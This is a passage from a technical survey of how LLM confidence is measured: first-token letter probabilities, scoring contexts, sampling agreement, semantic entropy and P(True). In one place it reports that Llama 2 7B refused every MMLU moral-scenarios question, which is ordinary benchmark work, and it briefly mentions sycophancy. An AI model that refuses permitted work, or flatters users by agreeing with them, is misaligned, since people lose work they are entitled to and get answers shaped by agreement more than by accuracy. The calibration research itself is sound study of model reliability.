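This gives four confidences that sum to one, but it hides how much probability the letters had before normalising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chat model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.97 as the first token of its reply, and gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.012, 0.004, 0.003 and 0.001. After normalising, A has a confidence of 0.60, although the four letters together had only 2% of the probability. That total is therefore worth reporting too.

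### Replies that do not start with the answer

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the most probable first letter differs from the answer the model then writes. It tested six tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and used a trained classifier to identify which option each written reply gave. The MMLU results below come from a prompt that asked for only a single letter.

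| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

Accuracy is a poor check for whether the answer read from the first token matches the answer the model writes. Mistral 7B v0.1 scored almost the same with either method, although the two answers disagreed on about one question in seven. Wang and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but a mismatch invalidates such a measurement because the confidence then applies to an answer the model never gave.

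Refusals cause some of the mismatches. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but its first-token probabilities still gave an answer letter each time. On survey questions about public issues, where refusals are common, its mismatch rate reached 66.2%.

Telling the models to start with a letter lowered the mismatch on the survey questions for five of the six models. Showing an example of the format often increased the mismatch. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction without an example. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more robust than first-token scores to changes in the prompts. The two were equally robust only for a Mistral model, whose first tokens matched its written answers.

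These models date from 2023, and the larger ones had lower mismatch rates, so the figures may overstate the problem for current models. Researchers can still avoid it easily by letting the model write its reply and then scoring the letter it wrote, or by beginning the reply with "Answer:" so that a letter is the natural next token.

### Rival phrasings

An answer written as a word or phrase also loses probability to other phrasings of the same answer, as "George Washington" did to "Washington" in the earlier example. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a language model would be more likely to write "Bathtub", which isn't listed.

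Their correction divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a short generic text for the same kind of task, $x_{\text{domain}}$:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

For the bath question, the generic text is "? the answer is:". A rare phrase like "Whirlpool bath" has a low probability after both the question and the generic text, so the ratio of the two shows how much the question raised it. With the largest GPT-3 model, choosing answers by this ratio raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7%, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage. The method is designed for choosing between options, and the ratio can't serve directly as confidence because it can be far above one.

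Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different phrasings gives a number closer to a probability for the answer itself. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) groups sampled answers by meaning and sums the token probabilities in each group. It also tries dividing each group's sum by the total for all groups. If the samples put 0.30 on one phrasing of an answer, 0.15 on another and 0.05 on a rival answer, the first group has a confidence of 0.45 without this division and 0.90 with it. The remaining 0.50 of the probability lies on strings that were never sampled, which the division leaves out.

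Listing the options in the prompt largely removes the competition. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, the total probability on the answer choices came close to 100% for every model once the prompt listed them and included one worked example. This helps with exam questions, but most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with options.

### What the chat template adds

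Tuned models normally receive text inside a chat template, a set of special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. To separate its effect from that of tuning, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran their tuned models on MMLU with and without the template. The template accounts for the smaller part of the rise in ECE described earlier, adding 0.027 on average and from 0.002 to 0.049 across the six models.

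The template's contribution is less certain than tuning's. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies in their results match multiples of 1/285 after rounding, which suggests they used about 285 questions, or five per MMLU subject. With so few questions, ECE can easily shift by a few points, and they give no intervals for this comparison. The wording also differed, since the prompt without the template introduced a multiple-choice question "(with answer)", while in the prompt with the template the user told the model to answer the question. Some of the 0.027 may therefore come from the instruction rather than the template.

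### The same answers in three contexts

In the experiment introduced earlier, Kim and Kang isolate the effect of the scoring context by scoring the same fixed answers in three contexts. The questions come from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, without answer options. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set, which they call settings, has 734 to 1,155 answers.

In the bare context, the user's turn contains the question followed by "Answer:", and the reply begins with the model's answer. In the "Answer:" slot, the user's turn contains only the question, and the reply begins with "Answer:". In the "Guess:" slot, the user's turn contains the full prompt from Tian and colleagues, and the reply begins with "Guess:". The model produced its answer in this same context.

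| Averages over 20 settings | Mean score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score, bare context | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score, "Answer:" slot | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score, "Guess:" slot | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated probability | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |

Scoring the same answers in the "Guess:" slot of the prompt that produced them, instead of after the bare question, raised the mean token score from 0.149 to 0.732 but hardly changed the average ECE. The scores were too low in 18 of the 20 settings with the bare question and too high in all 20 with the "Guess:" slot. The ECE ignores the direction of an error, so scores that are too low and scores that are too high can give the same ECE. Question difficulty also affects which context has the lower ECE. The "Guess:" slot was better calibrated in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 50%, but in none of the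 settings with accuracy below 50%, where low scores are closer to the actual accuracy.

The token score's average AUROC rose from 0.568 in the bare context to 0.757 in the "Guess:" slot, and it rose in every setting. Rescaling can't change the AUROC, so the new context must have reordered the answers as well as raised their scores. Stated probability has an AUROC of 0.702, between the two.

Kim and Kang compare the two channels by the gap between their scores on a given metric. Changing the context from bare to "Guess:" moved the ECE gap by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the 0.304 gap in the bare context. The AUROC gap moved by 0.189, more than its original size of 0.145. The 8 flips mentioned earlier were under ECE, and the better channel also flipped in 8 settings under AUROC. Kim and Kang counted a flip only if the 95% intervals excluded zero in both contexts. Without that condition,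 the AUROC count would have been 13.

### Which part of the prompt matters

The "Guess:" slot differs from the other contexts in both its instruction and its opening word. To separate the effects of the two, Kim and Kang scored the same answers under four user prompts, each with both opening words. The answer-only instruction asks for only a short guess.

| User prompt | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" | Mean score, "Answer:" | Mean score, "Guess:" |
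|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Answer-only instruction | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Full prompt without the probability request | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

Most of the change comes from asking for a short answer. With "Guess:" as the opening word, adding the request for a probability left the AUROC almost unchanged but raised the mean score from 0.663 to 0.732. The size of each effect depends on the order in which the pieces are added, so the table doesn't give a single breakdown of the total.

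A plausible explanation is that a chat model given only a question tends to reply in full sentences, the same habit that causes first-token mismatches. A short answer at the start of the reply then gets a low probability even when the model would have reached the same answer later, so the score partly measures how natural a short reply is for that question. The results for base models, which have no chat training, fit this explanation. The context moved their ECE gap by only 0.140, and their AUROC rose in just 9 of 20 settings. But base models often ignored the requested format, and Kim and Kang could use less than 16% of the rows for two of the five base models.

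The score also depends on where the answer came from. Kim and Kang had the models answer every question again under the answer-only instruction and scored both sets of answers. In the bare context the two sets had nearly the same average score, but in the "Guess:" slot the answers generated there scored 0.187 higher. This is partly because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step of its own context. A threshold set on a model's own answers will therefore be too strict for answers from elsewhere. The second set had an AUROC of 0.775 when scored under the instruction that produced it, 0.730 in the "Guess:" slot and 0.573 in the bare context.

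Corrections fitted in one context also fail in another. After correction with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from score to accuracy, the Brier score was 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 in the "Guess:" slot. Applying either context's curve to the other's scores raised the Brier score to about 0.32 in both cases (an increase of 0.124 to 0.149), which is worse than reporting 0.5 for every answer.

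### The correctness rule and the answer format

By default, Kim and Kang count an answer as correct if, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, it matches an accepted answer or one of the two strings contains the other. They also tested exact matching, leaving out TruthfulQA because almost no answer to it passed. In the other 15 settings, exact matching lowered accuracy from 49.3% to 38.7%. It changed the ECE gap by 0.181 in the bare context but by only 0.005 in the "Guess:" slot.

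The difference arises because token scores in the bare context are mostly below the accuracy, while stated probabilities are above it. Stricter grading lowers the accuracy, which improves the calibration of the token scores and worsens that of the stated probabilities. In the "Guess:" slot, both measures are already too high, so stricter grading worsens their calibration about equally. A researcher can therefore make token probabilities look better calibrated by tightening the grading, without changing the model.

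The context affects the ECE gap less on multiple-choice questions. When the models saw the options for SciQ and MMLU and answered with a letter, the gap changed by 0.071 on average, and by 0.027 without Qwen3.5-9B, the one model with a large shift. However, the bare prompt in this test already asked for a single letter, and that instruction may explain the smaller shift as much as the options do.

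### What to report

Kim and Kang turn these results into a checklist for anyone who compares stated and token confidence. The right-hand column gives the evidence from their experiments.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The prompt and decoding method that produced the answer | Answers scored 0.187 higher than rival answers in the context that produced them |
| That the score and the label both refer to the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead cut the mean score in the "Guess:" slot from 0.732 to 0.273 |
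| The full scoring context, including the chat template and where the answer starts | Moved the ECE gap by 0.287 |
| How the token probabilities are combined | Using the first token instead of the geometric mean moved the ECE gap by 0.054 to 0.060 |
| The correctness rule and answer format | Exact matching moved the ECE gap by up to 0.181 |
| A ranking metric such as AUROC beside ECE | AUROC rose by 0.189 between contexts with nearly equal ECE |
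| The ECE estimator and its bins | Other estimators moved the gap by 0.027 at most |
| Paired intervals for the gap | Five of the 13 apparent AUROC flips were not supported by the intervals |

Ninth, when the model rates an answer that someone supplies, the report should give the answer's source and exact wording, since both can change the stated confidence.

Scoring the reference answer also raised the AUROC in the "Guess:" slot from 0.757 to 0.783, so this mistake can make token probabilities look better than they are. The gain isn't available in practice, because nobody has the reference answer when deciding whether to trust a reply.

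These numbers come from a limited set of conditions. The main experiments used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, short English questions and string matching instead of human grading. The models did not reason before answering, and Qwen3.5-9B ran with its thinking mode off. Kim and Kang repeated the comparison on four larger models, up to Qwen2.5-72B, and found shifts at least as large, although the 72B model answered only 250 questions from three of the four sets. They did not test any closed models.

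Kim and Kang also checked how 12 published studies obtained the scores they compared with stated confidence. The studies used 15 methods, and the papers gave the scoring context for 11 of them. Six of the 11 used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five used one that did. The sample is small and hand-picked, but it suggests that studies disagree partly because they read token probabilities in different contexts. Anyone using answer probability as a filter is safest reading it under the exact prompt that will produce the answers, because probabilities from that prompt ranked the answers best and the threshold will be applied there.

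## Agreement among repeated samples

To compute sampling agreement, a researcher draws $n$ answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. The agreement is the share of answers in the same group as the chosen answer, which usually comes from the largest group.

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, with these invented results.

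| Group | Sampled answers | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (4), "It's Canberra" (2) | 6 | 0.6 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" (2), "Sydney, New South Wales" (1) | 3 | 0.3 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" (1) | 1 | 0.1 |

The confidence in "Canberra" is 0.6. If a program shows the user a single reply instead of the majority answer, and that reply is "Sydney", its confidence is 0.3.

### Deciding which answers match

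The simplest way to group answers is to compare the strings. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. String matching works well for option letters and whole numbers but splits answers that differ only in form. In the example, it would give "Canberra" a confidence of 0.4. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, which a model can write in several formats.

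An alternative is to group two answers together only if each entails the other. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) gave pairs of answers, together with the question, to a small model trained to label one text as entailing another, contradicting it or neither. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none match. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the method was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages.

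A general-purpose language model can also act as the grader. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to judge whether one answer entailed the other, because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. The method still failed on a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups, which made the model look unsure. A looser test would merge them, but it might also merge answers that differ, which would make confidence too high.

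### Semantic entropy

Agreement uses only the size of one group. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, uses the whole distribution over meanings:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Here $c$ is a group of answers with the same meaning and $p(s \mid x)$ is the probability of the string $s$ given the question $x$. If token probabilities aren't available, $p(c \mid x)$ can be estimated as the share of samples in $c$. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy and found that it performed about as well as the full version.

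For the ten answers above, with natural logarithms, the discrete version gives

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

Treating each distinct string as its own group would give an entropy of 1.47, because it would then include uncertainty about wording. Ten matching answers give 0, and ten different ones give $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Entropy can also differ between cases with the same agreement. A model that splits its samples five and five between two answers has an agreement of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. If five samples match and the other five are all different, the agreement is still 0.5 but the entropy is 1.50.

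The estimated entropy also depends on how the groups are weighted. The estimator printed in Kuhn and colleagues' paper averages $-\log p(c \mid x)$ over the groups with equal weight, which would give 1.34 in the example if the shares were used as probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its normalised probability, as in the calculation above.

Researchers usually judge semantic entropy by AUROC instead of ECE because it isn't a probability. Farquhar and colleagues tested six tuned models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five question sets. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy computed from token probabilities without grouping. The gap between the two entropies suggests that much of the benefit comes from grouping by meaning.

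Two biographies of the same person can include different facts without contradicting each other, so measuring agreement among long replies takes an extra step. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into individual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. They computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

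### Number of samples and temperature

With ten samples, random variation is often a bigger problem than the score's resolution of 0.1. If a model gives an answer with probability 0.7, that answer's share of ten samples has a standard error of 0.14, compared with 0.05 for 100 samples. Small samples also produce too many scores of exactly 1.0. For example, an answer with probability 0.9 will appear in all ten samples 35% of the time.

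Agreement generally predicts accuracy better with more samples. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well agreement predicts a model's expected accuracy on a question, rather than the correctness of one response. For Qwen3-8B, the Brier score improved in all seven comparisons when the number of samples rose from 5 to 10, and again from 10 to 20. The largest improvement between 5 and 20 samples was from 0.202 to 0.152. For another model, two of the seven scores were worse with 20 samples than with 5.

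Temperature changes agreement even though the model's knowledge stays the same. In the earlier example of two tokens with logits 2 and 0, the likelier token would make up 69% of samples on average at temperature 2.5 and 98% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, every sample becomes the same and agreement is always 1.

Kuhn and colleagues found that higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers, and that semantic entropy ranked answers best at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and reported that the sampling details made little difference. Both measured how well the score ranks answers. Calibration also depends on the level of the score, so it is more sensitive to the choice of temperature. Studies use different temperatures, so an agreement of 0.9 in one paper doesn't mean the same thing as 0.9 in another. *Mirror-Consistency*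 (2024) samples at 0.4, following earlier work by Lyu and colleagues on sample consistency, while Cacioli uses 0.7 and Wei and colleagues use 1.

### Answer frequency and stated confidence on SimpleQA

The SimpleQA paper compares accuracy with both sampling agreement and stated confidence for the same OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. To measure agreement, Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times at temperature 1 and recorded how often the most common answer appeared. Accuracy rose with this frequency for every model, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal. The researchers also asked the models for a best guess and a percentage confidence. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it, so the models were consistently overconfident. On both measures, the larger models were better calibrated than their "mini" versions.

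This favours agreement, but the two plots are not directly comparable. One uses 15 bins of equal width and the other uses 30 bins with equal numbers of answers, and the paper gives no ECE for either. The most common answer may also differ from the single guess that came with a percentage, as in the ten-sample comparison by Tian and colleagues. String matching probably favours agreement too. It counts different wordings of the same answer as different answers, which lowers the frequency without making the answer any less correct, so an overconfident model can look better calibrated.

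The choice of questions has the opposite effect, making models similar to GPT-4 look more overconfident on SimpleQA than on ordinary questions, whichever measure of confidence is used. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four model replies, mostly from versions of GPT-4, was wrong. This removed questions that those models always get right but kept ones they always get wrong.

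### Long scientific answers

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* makes the strongest case for agreement. It compares four methods on 685,000 responses from 12 tuned and reasoning models, with ten responses per prompt. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All four methods scored the same saved responses, so differences in their results can't come from differences in the text.

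Of the four methods, only agreement on the final answer was well calibrated. Stated confidence and P(True) clustered near the top of the scale whether or not the answer was right. The fourth method multiplies together the confidence scores of all the tokens in an answer, which drove the scores of long answers towards zero.

The result is less general than it sounds. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged separately whether each of the four options was correct, and the study measured agreement over these yes-or-no judgements. A model that always chooses the same wrong option misjudges that option and the correct one, but rightly rejects the other two. Its agreement is 1.0 and its accuracy over the four judgements is 0.5, whereas scoring the option it chose would give an accuracy of 0. Scoring each option separately therefore makes repeated mistakes look less serious. This doesn't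 affect the arithmetic questions, where the study grouped answers by their final number and also found good calibration.

One of the study's summary measures, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, is also lenient. A model whose accuracy was always half its confidence would get a perfect correlation, though the study's calibration plots would show the error.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion on GPQA by scoring the option chosen. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 samples from GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question at temperature 1. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples for 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Its ECE was 0.41, against 0.30 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions, although the two had similar accuracy.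 Scoring each option separately would have reduced the 48% error rate to about 24%, assuming the model consistently accepted one option and rejected the rest.

The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions. Ding again got an ECE of 0.41 for GPT-4.1, against 0.34 for the mini model, but the gap was too small to be statistically significant on so few questions.

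Ding also compared three channels on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini.

| Channel | Questions scored | ECE | Rank correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement | 50 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| P(True) | 50 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

The confidence intervals are wide, and the stated percentage could be read for only 39 of the questions, so the results don't establish which measure is best calibrated. They do show that agreement can be poorly calibrated on hard questions even where it is no worse than the alternatives.

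### Errors repeated in every sample

If a model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same wrong answer in every sample, and agreement will be 1.0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations (wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next) rather than errors a model makes consistently.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all meant the same thing. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. As models improve, self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of their mistakes.

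The next table shows how well three methods separated each kind of error from correct answers. Each entry is the range of AUROC scores across four models and two question sets.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Answer probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors partly because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. Some correct answers vary between samples, so the wrong answers can look more certain than those correct answers, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5. Answer probability and P(True) also got worse on these errors, which is more informative. P(True) held up better than semantic entropy, so it may catch some errors that agreement misses.

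If a model prefers a wrong answer, extra samples mostly measure that preference more precisely. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether samples agree on wrong answers more often than the model's preferences for particular answers would produce. They estimated those preferences from other runs of the same question, then simulated independent samples from them. For five open models, the simulation reproduced almost all the observed agreement on wrong answers. In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, it reproduced 81% to 93% of that agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with integer answers. The open-model and GPT-4.1 data came from different sampling procedures, so the difference between the model families may not be real.

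Checking with a different model is more promising. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained a probe on a second model's activations as it read the first model's answer. Combining this probe with one trained on the first model improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test. However, Ding found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

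### The cost of sampling

Answer probability takes almost no computation beyond generating the answer, and a stated percentage or P(True) needs at most a short extra request. Sampling agreement multiplies the computation needed to generate the answer by the number of samples. Ten GPQA responses of average length come to about 24,000 tokens, and the option-by-option design in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* needs four times as many. Running the samples in parallel saves time but not computation. Grouping the answers usually adds little computation, because with ten answers at most 45 pairs need checking, and a small entailment model can compare them.

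Cacioli tried to avoid repeated sampling by training Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on ten earlier samples. The AUROC of its stated confidence on new TriviaQA questions rose from 0.554 to 0.774, but its accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points and it almost always wrote either 5% or 95%. This result was exploratory and came after the planned version of the experiment had failed. Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves, but that figure is based on how many samples were correct, which requires the answer key and differs from agreement. Ten identical wrong answers would have a correct count of 0 despite agreeing completely.

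## Asking a model whether a given answer is true

To measure P(True), a researcher asks the model in words, as with stated confidence, whether a given answer is true, then reads the probability the model assigns to the token "True". The answer can come from the model itself, another model or a person.

### The procedure

Kadavath and colleagues sampled an answer $\hat{y}$ to a question $x$ at temperature 1 and put both into the True/False prompt described earlier, $q(x, \hat{y})$. The probabilities of the two option letters, A for True and B for False, give the confidence:

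$$P(\text{True} \mid x, \hat{y}) = \frac{p(\text{A} \mid q)}{p(\text{A} \mid q) + p(\text{B} \mid q)}$$

If A has probability 0.72 and B has 0.24, P(True) is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.24) = 0.75. As with other lettered questions, dividing by the sum excludes any probability that went to other tokens.

The probability a model gives to the option "True" can rank answers even when the model would write "True" after every one. That probability may be 0.99 for one answer and 0.70 for another. Because the model chooses between option letters, different phrasings also do not split the probability, however long the answer is.

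Kadavath and colleagues first tested whether a model could judge an answer on its own by replacing the last option of each multiple-choice question with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely. They got better results with a True/False format, in which they paired each question with its correct answer and with a randomly chosen wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated on a broad collection of tests, except that it was overconfident at probabilities near 0 and 1.

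### Results from 2022

The main experiments used four pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. These models are now old, and none had the tuning that chat models receive. The models answered trivia and arithmetic questions, filled in the missing word of a passage, solved maths word problems and wrote Python functions.

The models judged their own answers less accurately than answers written by people, probably because a model's own wrong answers are ones it already rates as plausible. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whichever model judged them.

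P(True) was fairly well calibrated when the prompt included twenty worked examples from the same test. Without them, it was poorly calibrated and typically stayed near 0.5, although right answers still tended to score higher than wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues call this condition "zero-shot", but its prompt included six handwritten examples. Adding examples from the test improved calibration much more than AUROC, so a badly calibrated P(True) may still be useful for ranking answers.

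Larger models judged answers better on almost every task. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. The Brier scores show this trend less clearly because the smallest models got nearly every coding and maths problem wrong. A model that is almost always wrong can get a very good Brier score by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

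Kadavath and colleagues warned that their methods might work less well after tuning. They briefly tested RLHF-tuned models on other questions and found them badly calibrated, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 corrected most of the miscalibration on three tests.

### Showing the model its other answers

P(True) improved when the prompt also included other answers the model had given. Kadavath and colleagues sampled five answers to the same question, listed them as "brainstormed ideas" and asked the model whether one of them was true. This helped considerably on trivia, arithmetic and predicting missing words, and less on code and maths solutions. Combining the list with twenty worked examples gave the best Brier scores on all of the tasks.

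Some of this gain may come from sampling agreement. In the handwritten prompt, each of the three answers marked true appears three times among its five brainstormed ideas, and each of the three marked false appears once. A model could get all six examples right by counting repeats. The smaller gain on long answers fits this explanation, since two programs or worked solutions rarely match word for word. The list may also help in other ways, for instance by including a better answer. The method needs five samples instead of one, so it is fairer to compare it with sampling agreement than with a single stated percentage.

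### P(IK), a forecast made before answering

The same paper introduces P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". It is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, and the model gives it without seeing any proposed answer. Its target is the share of sampled answers that are right:

$$P(\text{IK} \mid x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[y \text{ is correct}]$$

In the earlier example of the first US president, the model put 92% of its probability on correct answers, so the ideal P(IK) is 0.92, whichever answer it gives. The ideal P(True) is 1 for "George Washington" or "Washington" and 0 for "John Adams". P(IK) can therefore help decide whether to ask the model a question, while P(True) can help decide whether to accept a particular answer.

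Unlike P(True), P(IK) requires training. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the network and sampled 30 answers from the model for each training question. If 20 were right, they put the question in the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the whole model on this data.

After the 52-billion-parameter model was trained on TriviaQA, its P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on the missing-word task. Adding that task and two others to the training raised the missing-word AUROC to 0.853. On unfamiliar tasks, P(IK) was often poorly calibrated, mostly because it was too low. It did respond sensibly to new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the one in Idaho.

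P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, the researchers compared two models, A and B, of the same size but with different pretraining data, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on model A's. The difference of about 0.06 for each model is some evidence of self-knowledge, but general difficulty could still explain much of the variation in P(IK).

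### A weak result for GPT-3.5

Tian and colleagues included a version of P(True), called "'Is True' prob.", in their 2023 comparison and tested it only on GPT-3.5. The table compares its ECE with that of label probability, which measures agreement across ten samples. "Scaled" means after temperature scaling.

| Question set | "Is True" | "Is True", scaled | Label probability | Label probability, scaled |
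|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.164 | 0.159 | 0.140 | 0.097 |
| SciQ | 0.312 | 0.309 | 0.256 | 0.180 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.451 | 0.317 |

"Is True" did worse on all three sets, and scaling hardly helped. However, Tian and colleagues also estimated the probability of "True" by sampling. A small batch of samples will often contain only "True" and give a confidence of 1.0, so this method loses the fine gradation that distinguishes P(True) from a written verdict.

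The scaled Brier scores were 0.165, 0.309 and 0.476, almost identical to the scaled ECEs. This suggests that the model gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1.0, since both measures equal the error rate when every confidence is 1.0. Scaling does not change a confidence of 1.0. Label probability also had an advantage in the comparison because it returned the most common of ten answers, while "Is True" judged a single sampled answer.

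The result is therefore weak evidence against P(True) as Kadavath and colleagues defined it. But reading the token probability directly doesn't guarantee a useful spread. Gemma 3 4B, for example, had a very high ECE for P(True) on the four-option MMLU task.

### The same answer from the assistant or the user

Kadavath and colleagues point out that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell its own samples from text that someone else wrote. In a tuned model, the chat template's markers provide a way to do this. To test whether these markers change the model's confidence, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each option of an MMLU question in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct.

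Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn. Averaged over six open models, the difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for the seven-step word scale. The difference varied widely between models. P(True) rose by 31 points for Gemma 3 4B, while Llama 3.1 70B's percentages and word ratings rose by less than 3. For GPT-5.2, the differences on the same three measures were 8, 11 and 22 points. The effect also appeared on maths problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options, where the average difference for P(True) was 8 points.

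The researchers call this an "ownership bias". They suggest that the model rates an answer in its own turn as more likely to be true because it would have given a different one if it had been unsure. This is a guess that the MMLU experiment doesn't test directly. The researchers inserted most of the answers in the assistant's turn, including all the wrong ones, so the experiment measures the effect of labelling an answer as the model's own. The prompts for percentages and word ratings also asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, which may account for some of the difference. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, would clearly have the opposite effect.

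### Presenting the answer as the user's

As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking the model for its confidence. The table gives their average ECE and Brier score, in that order, for MMLU, scored over all four options of each question.

| Model and position of the answer | P(True) | Stated percentage | Word scale |
|---|---|---|---|
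| Base model | 0.096 / 0.163 | 0.393 / 0.342 | 0.340 / 0.288 |
| Tuned model, assistant's turn | 0.288 / 0.297 | 0.608 / 0.547 | 0.501 / 0.433 |
| Tuned model, user's turn | 0.190 / 0.208 | 0.429 / 0.352 | 0.240 / 0.181 |

The change improved every average, but the tuned models matched the base models only on the word scale. Much of the gain on that scale came from the two Qwen3 models, whose ECE fell from about 0.55 to 0.13. For P(True), the tuned models' average ECE was still about twice that of the base models, and only the two Llama models did better than their base versions.

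Since exactly one option in four is correct, a program that reported 0.25 for every option would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.188. With the answer in the user's turn, P(True) and stated percentages still have worse average Brier scores than that program, and the word scale is barely better.

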